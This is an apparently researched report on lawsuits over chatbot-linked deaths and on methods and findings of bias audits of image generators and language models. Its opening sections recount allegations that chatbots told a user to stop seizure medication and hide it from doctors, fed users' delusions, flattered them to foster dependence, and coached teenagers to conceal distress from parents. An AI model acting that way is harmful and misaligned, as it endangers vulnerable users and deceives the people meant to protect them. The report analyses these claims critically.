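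By 1 December Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families and OpenAI were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not negligent. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects like those of any other product.

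In a more recent case, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued OpenAI in a California state court on 27 October 2026 over the death of their daughter Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy. They allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and eventually stop her medication, wrote a schedule for doing so and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. According to Business Standard, they also allege that it reassured her as she described worrying symptoms. They claim that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The case is at its earliest stage.

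OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT. It responded similarly in May, when the parents of Sam Nelson, 19, sued over his fatal accidental overdose. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use but began doing so after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. If the logs show this change, the new model may have weakened an existing safeguard, although Nelson may also have changed how he asked.

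GPT-4o was an older version by October 2026, but it was still available when Wan used it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she died, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). The company's answer therefore covers the risk to today's users but not whether the product was safe for her.

The removal of GPT-4o may not have ended the problem either. Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, a Lebanese couple, sued OpenAI in October over the death by suicide of their 15-year-old son Mathias on 22 April 2026. They allege that from January, ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). On 30 March, more than six weeks after GPT-4o's removal, he asked ChatGPT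 directly about ending his life. His parents allege that it alerted neither them nor the authorities.

In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), Mathias's father points out that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This is some of the family's weaker evidence, because those words are central to ancient ethics and a harmless tutor would use them often too. The reply to Mathias's question on 30 March is much more informative, because a tester can compare it with what OpenAI says its model should do when a child raises suicide.

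Google faces similar allegations over Gemini. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued the company in California, alleging that Gemini told her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She did not attempt suicide. The parents also allege that Google's executives knew the Gemini model released in December 2025 was its most dangerous yet, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Google said its search products, including their AI features, direct people in crisis to real-world help.

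### States against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. The lawsuit's claims include negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks, suppressed internal safety warnings and marketed ChatGPT to children. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and age-detection tools, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues*.

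On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to halt the development of new OpenAI models until further safety measures were in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). He argued that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

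Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the eight complaints and found that they share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states object to successive models, which they say promote violence and suicide, give dangerous medical advice and encourage delusions. They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends.

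OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts. It also said teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. An average can hide a small group of very heavy users, so this figure is weak evidence against a claim about dependence. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, company spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

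Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). It was the tenth state to sue. A family suing over a death has to connect ChatGPT to that death, while a state claiming deception can focus on whether OpenAI's safety statements were misleading.

### Were the harms foreseeable?

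In negligence and product law, a harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable company should have expected harm of that kind, whether or not its staff did. The eight states argue that the risks to teenagers and the public met this standard, according to an AP report in Arab News. They also argue that whistleblowers and internal critics had made OpenAI aware of the dangers. OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit includes the phrase "unforeseeable use".

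Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee people discussing suicide with ChatGPT, because its safety evaluations already covered the model's answers on that subject by May 2025. It has a better argument if the harm is that safeguards would gradually fail over a long conversation with a particular teenager. Microsoft's experience with Bing weakens that argument, because in February 2023 Microsoft publicly blamed long conversations for the misbehaviour of a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. However, Bing was erratically hostile and affectionate, which is quite different from agreeing with a user's despair.

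The plaintiffs claim that warnings were suppressed, while OpenAI's court answer describes the harm as unforeseen. At least for sycophancy, OpenAI's own publications better support a third explanation, that its staff had discussed the risk but no release test measured it. Lawsuits can force the company to hand over internal documents, which could show what it knew about the other risks.

After the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the accused gunman factual information available across the internet and had not encouraged him. In November 2026, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued that courts should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). These arguments are about the company's duties, and they could succeed even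 if violent misuse was entirely predictable.

Newer safeguards matter mainly for deciding what a court should order now. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, and AP noted that all the states' allegations might predate it. The states replied that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and that in its tests ChatGPT could not or did not detect when a user was a child. US courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so the improvements do not prove the families' case.

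### What a case report can establish

An authentic transcript shows that a system gave a particular reply, which is enough to refute a claim that it never does so, and gives testers a conversation they can try to reproduce. However, a plaintiff's lawyer chooses which passages to quote, and the full log may contain refusals, warnings or the user's attempts to get round them. Some allegations also rest on events that are in doubt. James Gates sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him, but prosecutors had dropped the charges against her in April for insufficient evidence.

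Case reports cannot show how often a behaviour occurs. Thirty-three suits are very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but most people misled by a chatbot never sue, and many never realise it. To estimate a rate, researchers need a sample of conversations chosen regardless of how they ended.

A case report usually cannot show that a chatbot caused a death. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. At that rate, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would have used it shortly before. If a chatbot raised the risk for this many users by 1%, it would cause about 450 additional deaths a year, and nobody could tell from individual cases which ones they were. The true figures depend on users' ages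 and countries, but people relying on case reports could easily conclude that a harmless chatbot was deadly or miss a real increase in deaths.

Causation is easier to trace when a person carries out specific advice than when months of philosophical discussion may have influenced a teenager's state of mind. If Bowen Wan reduced her medication on the schedule that her parents allege ChatGPT wrote, her records would link its answer to her actions. A court would still need medical evidence that the reduction caused her death, and might ask whether she would have reduced her medication anyway.

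One user's conversations with a chatbot can also raise more than one causal question. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. His estate sued in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both suits to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused his, and his ruling left both questions open.

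### Incident databases

Several organisations collect such reports for developers and researchers. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. These collections make it harder for developers to overlook earlier problems. For example, a company preparing a companion app in 2024 could have learned from the complaints about Replika to test for unwanted sexual advances.

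The counts in incident databases are much less useful as a measure of harm. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that someone reports, so a rise in either can increase it. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports 233 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, 56% more than in 2023. The total doesn't show whether systems became more harmful, more people used them, or journalists paid closer attention.

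Selective reporting also affects which harms become public. A death involving ChatGPT attracts national reporters and specialist lawyers, while a similar death involving an obscure app, or a conversation in a language that few journalists read, may attract neither. Once a law firm has won publicity for one case, other families know which firm to contact. The growth from 12 coordinated suits to 33 in ten months is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT became more dangerous during 2026.

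Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. The eight states' suits could count as eight incidents, one or none, since they largely repeat allegations about earlier events. News reports can also introduce errors. MLex described all 12 suits coordinated in February as wrongful-death suits, but the motion for coordination discussed eight of them and listed only five as involving wrongful death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). At most nine of the 12 could therefore have been wrongful-death suits, so a database that relied on the MLex summary would have counted at least three deaths too many.

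Bias is especially likely to go unreported, because it shows only when someone compares many answers, while a user can recognise an insult or a declaration of love in a single conversation.

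## Audits of image generators for bias

To look for bias in an image generator, an auditor writes a fixed set of prompts, such as "a photo of the face of a pilot", and generates many images from each. The auditor labels what the images show, usually the apparent gender or skin tone of the people, then compares the results with a baseline, such as the share of real pilots who are women.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) ran an early bias audit of Stable Diffusion, whose components are openly documented. They generated 100 images for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. Their classifier labelled all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women, although women are only a slight majority of US flight attendants. It labelled 99% of the software developers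 as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US workforce.

The same method works for objects and places. When a prompt named no region, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens looked more like the model's North American versions than its Asian or African ones. Auditors can also name a group in the prompt and examine the rest of the picture. In Stable Diffusion's images of a man with his car, an American man's car was shiny and new, while an Ethiopian man's car was in bad condition. Bianchi and colleagues showed two random images for each of these prompts, which illustrates the association but does not measure how often it appears.

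### The choice of baseline

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues audited two versions of Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 on 146 occupations. They generated 210 images of laboratory technicians with each system, and at that rate the whole audit would have covered about 92,000 images. They ranked the occupations by women's share of the US workforce in each, divided them into fifths, and estimated how many images in each fifth resembled pictures generated from prompts for women.

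| Occupations, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The margins of sampling error are below one percentage point, but whether a system counts as biased still depends on whether the baseline is equal shares of men and women or the real workforce. In the occupations with the highest share of women, DALL·E 2 comes close to equal shares, but its share of women is 30 points below the real one. In the occupations with the highest share of men, Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matches the workforce and is very far from equal shares. All three systems fail by either standard in the middle fifth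 of occupations. Because the two baselines nearly coincide there, occupations with a balanced workforce make the most convincing tests.

An auditor who thinks a generator should not associate a job with one gender can use equal shares of men and women as the benchmark. If the aim is for images to reflect the world, the auditor can use each gender's share of the workforce instead, but must then choose a country. Most of these audits use US figures, although the products have users everywhere.

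A third possible baseline is the training data, which would show whether the model exaggerated a skew or copied it. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examined pictures of lawyers from a version of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. This baseline proved difficult to estimate because training captions differ from the prompts people type. For example, if captions often specify "female lawyer" but rarely "male lawyer", the pictures captioned only "lawyer" will be more male than the collection's pictures of lawyers as a whole, and it is unclear which group an auditor should count. The study therefore measured how the bias changed with the settings used to generate images. Audits that report that a generator "amplifies" bias are usually comparing its pictures with the workforce, which does not show that the model added to the bias in its training data.

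### Labelling people by appearance

People in generated images have no actual gender or ethnicity, so an auditor can only record how they look. Bianchi and colleagues automated this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common mathematical space. They averaged CLIP's representations of photographs of people who had identified themselves as, for example, white or female, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. But CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion and has its own biases. If it associates software developers with whiteness, it could label a developer of ambiguous appearance white, and part of the 99% would then be due to CLIP's bias in labeling the images.

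Other classifiers have similar problems. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) cites an earlier audit of commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. An auditor using such a tool could undercount darker-skinned women even if the generator drew plenty of them. Lighting alone can also shift measured skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a standard set of ten tones. Balestri corrected for the colour of the background and measured only the skin areas of each face, but make-up can still affect the result.

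To avoid identity labels, Luccioni and colleagues generated 2,040 images from prompts that named genders and ethnicities, sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and checked which cluster each picture of a worker most resembled. The largest share of worker pictures, 40%, fell into a cluster dominated by prompts for white men. Because the clusters are mixed, the percentages in the table are not exact counts of women.

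They also had two models describe the pictures. One used gendered words in 98% of its captions and the other in only 46% of its answers. But among the gendered descriptions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, both mentioned women about 38% of the time. This agreement makes a large labelling error less likely, though both models could share the same bias.

### One occupation in full: judges

Bloomberg reporters analysed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images for *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). They sorted skin tones into six categories and labelled each person by hand as a man, a woman or ambiguous, according to *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*, a summary of the analysis. Women made up 3% of the judges in the images but 34% of US judges.

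The sampling error depends on how many images of judges the model generated. If it generated 100 and three showed women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 8.5%, using Wilson's method, which suits small shares. If it generated 300 and nine showed women, the interval narrows to between 1.6% and 5.6%. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap, and labelling error is unlikely to. If 34% of the images had shown women, the reporters would have had to label about nine in ten of those images as men or as ambiguous.

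The size of the gap depends on the baseline. Women's share of the images is 31 points below their share of the US judiciary and 47 points below an equal share. If women appeared in 10% of the relevant training pictures, for example, the model itself would have added only 7 points of skew. The confidence interval covers only one model and one prompt, so a different description of the job or a later version of Stable Diffusion could give a different share.

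Some of Bloomberg's other comparisons are weaker. Its team reported, in a thread kept by the AI Incident Database, that 70% of the fast-food workers in the images had darker skin, while 70% of real US fast-food workers are white. This compares skin tone with race, and many people who call themselves white on US surveys, including some Latinos, have fairly dark skin. The true discrepancy is probably smaller than the gap between these figures, but it is unlikely to be zero. The same problem affects the finding that the model produced five darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one, while fewer than half of US prisoners are people of colour.

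### Generators in 2025 and 2026

The tendency to depict people as white has persisted in some recent systems. Balestri tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in January 2026. He ran four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on both models, producing 3,200 images. More than 96% of the people looked white. Neither the world's population nor that of the United States is close to 96% white.

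Gemini mostly produced women, while GPT Image 1.5 mostly produced men, with lighter skin. A user who tried only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about image generators in general.

Balestri accessed both models through their developer APIs. People using the Gemini app or ChatGPT might see a different mix if those apps rewrite users' prompts.

A male skew in images of occupations has also persisted, at least in Stable Diffusion. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of the model on 20 occupations, using 100 images per occupation from each generation, or 8,000 in all. Men appeared in 76% of the images, and in 58% even for historically female occupations. Stable Diffusion XL was slightly more skewed than the older version 1.5 and more skewed than the newer version 3 Medium. A preliminary comparison suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five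 occupations.

Audits can reach opposite results for the same job. Luccioni and colleagues found that captions described cleaners as women more often than US figures would predict, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* found women under-represented among cleaners by at least 26 points. The audits tested different models with different prompts, and may have matched "cleaner" to different categories in the official statistics. Averages over many occupations are more reliable than the figure for any single job.

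In some systems the gender gap has narrowed or reversed. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two Stable Diffusion models favoured men, Meta's Emu was more balanced, and OpenAI's DALL·E favoured women. They suggested that DALL·E might favour women because OpenAI rewrites users' prompts. *BAFIS* (2026), which used automatic face labels, found an equal gender split in DALL·E 3. The results may differ because of the prompts used or because OpenAI changed its rewriting, which outsiders cannot see.

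*BAFIS* also compared English and German prompts. Gender bias was greater in English for most categories, but ethnic bias was stronger in German. A developer that tests only English prompts could therefore underestimate the ethnic bias German speakers encounter.

Some auditors now examine how generators depict people whose group the user has specified, as well as who appears by default. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 systems released since 2022, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney v8 and FLUX.2. Its prompts combine 14 ethnic or national terms, two sexes and eight occupations, with five images for each combination. The researchers made 51,300 images, including some from prompts that left out one of these details. Five images are far too few to judge a single combination, such as Korean female lawyers, because one image changes a share by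 20 percentage points. The researchers can draw conclusions only by pooling many combinations.

### What developers knew before release

OpenAI knew about DALL·E 2's occupational bias before the public could use it. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to red team the system, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Early tests found that the system tended to show white men by default and overly sexualised women, Machine Learning Times reported. That April, OpenAI published a document on the system's risks, with sample images of lawyers and flight attendants. The prompt "CEO" produced only white-looking men in suits, and "nurse" produced women, according to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*. OpenAI followed the red team's recommendation to limit the first release to trusted users and gave access to about 400 people.

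The document also reported that OpenAI's attempt to remove sexual content from the training data, partly to protect women, had made the model generate fewer images of women in general. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, defended the limited release to Vox by arguing that a company cannot predict everything and needs "to get in contact with reality". His argument is a good reason to look for unknown faults, but OpenAI had already documented the drop in images of women.

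Before opening DALL·E 2 to many more people in July 2022, OpenAI added a correction for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI reported in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The ratio alone doesn't show how often users said this, because it would fit a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

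Outside evidence on OpenAI's correction is mixed. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E showed workers with a range of skin tones and genders, but that less familiar stereotypes remained. When they requested a disabled woman leading a meeting, the image showed her apparently listening to someone else. They suspected that OpenAI had concentrated on occupations because researchers had studied those most. In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues found that DALL·E 2 was the most skewed of the three systems they tested, even on occupations. They could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, so either the correction was missing from the service they used or it worked poorly on their wording.

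OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that in an early trial, before the model's general release, the people in its images tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague requests, though early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. OpenAI tested this rewriting internally, using scores that are meaningful only relative to each other, with higher being better. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing trade-offs with speed, performance and user experience.

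There is less public evidence about other developers. Luccioni and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion 1.4's documentation as an example of how developers often describe bias in broad terms. This suggests that its developers knew of the general problem, though they may not have known the figures for particular jobs. Google had known since at least 2024 that users objected to both too little and too much variety in pictures of people, but it is unclear whether it measured Nano Banana's defaults before release.

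OpenAI's reporting on demographic bias has become less informative. OwnYourAI, a vendor's blog, reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4o's image generator with DALL·E 3 in 2025 and found that the newer generator depicted more varied people, with some skew remaining. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains no test of demographic bias. It reports that when testers tried to obtain forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones, 99.1% of the results were acceptable or caught by a filter. This test would not detect a generator that drew every judge as a white man, because such pictures are not forbidden. OpenAI may have tested for bias without publishing the results, but outsiders can no longer compare its figures with their own.

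## Audits of language models for bias

Auditors of language models can often use matched pairs to avoid the dispute over baselines that complicates audits of image generators. They write two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as an applicant's name, a speaker's dialect or a text's author, and compare the outputs. Any systematic difference between the outputs then counts as bias.

The method comes from studies of employers, in which researchers send out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. One such experiment found that 108 large US companies contacted applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated that experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about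 6,000 real US job advertisements, then told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They switched off the random variation that models normally add to their answers, so that chance would not produce different answers for the two applicants in a pair.

### How many pairs are enough

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the audit from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. Bias could appear only in the other 1,396 pairs. The model accepted the applicant with the white name and rejected the one with the Black name in 953 of them, and did the reverse in 443. The acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for applicants with white names, or (953 − 443) / 24,024.

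If names made no difference, the split decisions would fall each way about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it cannot plausibly explain 186.

A small audit of GPT-3.5-turbo would have shown almost nothing. With 100 pairs, the auditor could expect about six split decisions, perhaps four favouring the white name and two the Black name. Six tosses of a fair coin give a result at least that uneven 69% of the time. An auditor needs roughly 7.85*d*/*g*² pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap *g* when a share *d* of the pairs split, which is about 1,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo. With the same share of split decisions, detecting a gap of 0.4 points would take more than 28,000 pairs, because halving the gap quadruples the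 number needed.

These formulas treat every pair as independent, but four pairs shared each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, an audit of 14 unbiased models would find at least one "significant" gap about half the time. When the researchers applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, the racial gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.37 points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (0.40 points) were no longer statistically significant.

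### Dialect and direct questions

Matched pairs can reveal a bias that a model does not express when asked about it. The best-known example is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in *Nature*. It covers 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old.

The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, with translations into standard American English. They placed each text in a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be", without mentioning race, and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, since people who speak different dialects may write about different subjects, and the results were largely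 the same.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with adjectives such as "intelligent", "ambitious" and "brilliant". The adjectives it associated most strongly with speakers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. For defendants said to have committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

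Direct questions missed this bias because they name the group. Developers filter openly racist text out of training data, and people who rate a model's answers can recognise an insult to Black Americans and mark it down. But raters could detect a slightly less favourable guess about the character of someone who writes "they be feelin" only by comparing it with the guess for the standard English version, which they would not normally see.

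Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, to see how such training affects the gap between results for direct questions and for dialect. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for direct questions rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the average for dialect moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. The gap therefore more than doubled, from 0.9 to 2.1.

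The figures from Hofmann and colleagues support the claim that training on human feedback improved what raters could see but left dialect prejudice roughly unchanged. This is narrower than their conclusion that such training teaches models to conceal racism. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models, and guessing about the person who wrote a tweet is quite different from making a decision about a job applicant. Still, a developer who tested only with direct questions would have recorded a large improvement and seen no sign of the remaining prejudice.

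### Hiring audits that disagree

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men as well as white applicants. None of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 with results for gender significantly favoured men. Most had gaps in the opposite direction. The table gives the gaps for five models in percentage points, where a positive number means the model favoured white or male names.

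| Model | White minus Black names | Male minus female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the largest in favour of women, at 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure.

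Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and later brought some of them back. This is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of other changes. The claim of a reversal also depends on a single model from 2023. Release date also cannot fully explain the differences, because Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B came out only four months after Llama 3.1 8B and had a racial gap of just 0.16 points.

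The prompt can affect measured bias more than the choice of model does. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with a simple test like those in earlier studies, giving the model a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. Earlier studies had concluded that such an instruction was enough to prevent bias, and the first results agreed, with racial gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instruction but added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

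Adding details about Meta raised the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all conditions, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. The researchers removed phrases about people from all backgrounds from the text of Meta's page, since these might have prompted the models to favour minorities, but the bias remained similar in size.

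Small changes to the task affected the bias in ways that would be hard to predict. When the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the bias disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

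Removing names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college is an indirect cue to race, as dialect is, but this bias was the opposite of the one that Hofmann and colleagues found. The results do not contradict each other, because the two studies tested different cues and different models. One model could show both biases if training had led it to favour applicants it identified as Black without changing its bias against the dialect.

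Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal activity than by rewriting the prompt. They averaged the activity for inputs about each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction *u* that represents, say, race. Each new input produces an activity vector *v*, which they replaced with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the groups. After the edit every candidate sits at that midpoint, so the model can no longer tell the groups apart along *u*. This usually cut the bias to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It cost little general ability in most models, though one lost 3.7 points on a standard knowledge test. Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this, so an employer using a commercial model through its developer's service usually cannot.

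Both audits tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes the effect of the set-up easier to see. Gao and colleagues measured a racial gap of 0.37 points, while Karvonen and Marks measured a gap of at least 6 points when the prompt included details about Meta. Gao's prompt also named the employer, but it didn't describe the company's culture or tell the model not to discriminate. The résumés were different too. Depending on which audit they read, an employer could reasonably conclude that the model was nearly fair or seriously biased.

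Results can vary with the résumé even within one audit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical nameless ones, which shows whether a gap comes from a penalty for one group or a bonus for another. One Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé for a fraud-related job lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. One Claude model rated a strong résumé for a human-resources job higher with either, while a DeepSeek model rated that résumé higher only with a woman's name. Comparing only male and female names would have missed any penalty or bonus that both shared.

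The audits' findings are therefore less consistent than their headlines suggest. An old model favoured white and male candidates, while the newer models that showed a bias mostly favoured Black and female candidates. Both the presence and the size of a bias can change with the prompt. The relevant audit for an employer is one that tests the exact model, instructions and kind of résumé it plans to use. Bias in either direction would be unfair to some applicants because of their race or gender.

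### A preference for machine-written text

Few auditors had considered whether models discriminate against text written by people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films for *AI–AI bias* (2025). Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote their own versions. The same models then chose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a model, without being told which was which.

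These pairs are less closely matched than résumés with different names, because two descriptions of a product can differ in quality as well as authorship. The researchers therefore asked people to make the same choices, and counted as bias only the extent to which models preferred machine-written text more than people did. For descriptions by GPT-4, the results were:

| Item | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
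|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

With text by GPT-3.5 the pattern was similar for products and papers, but for films the models and people chose almost identically.

The order of the descriptions also affected the choices. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first product 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders so that this bias would not favour either human or machine-written text, but it can still make a preference look weaker than it is. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, the auditor would record a preference for machine-written text of only 58%.

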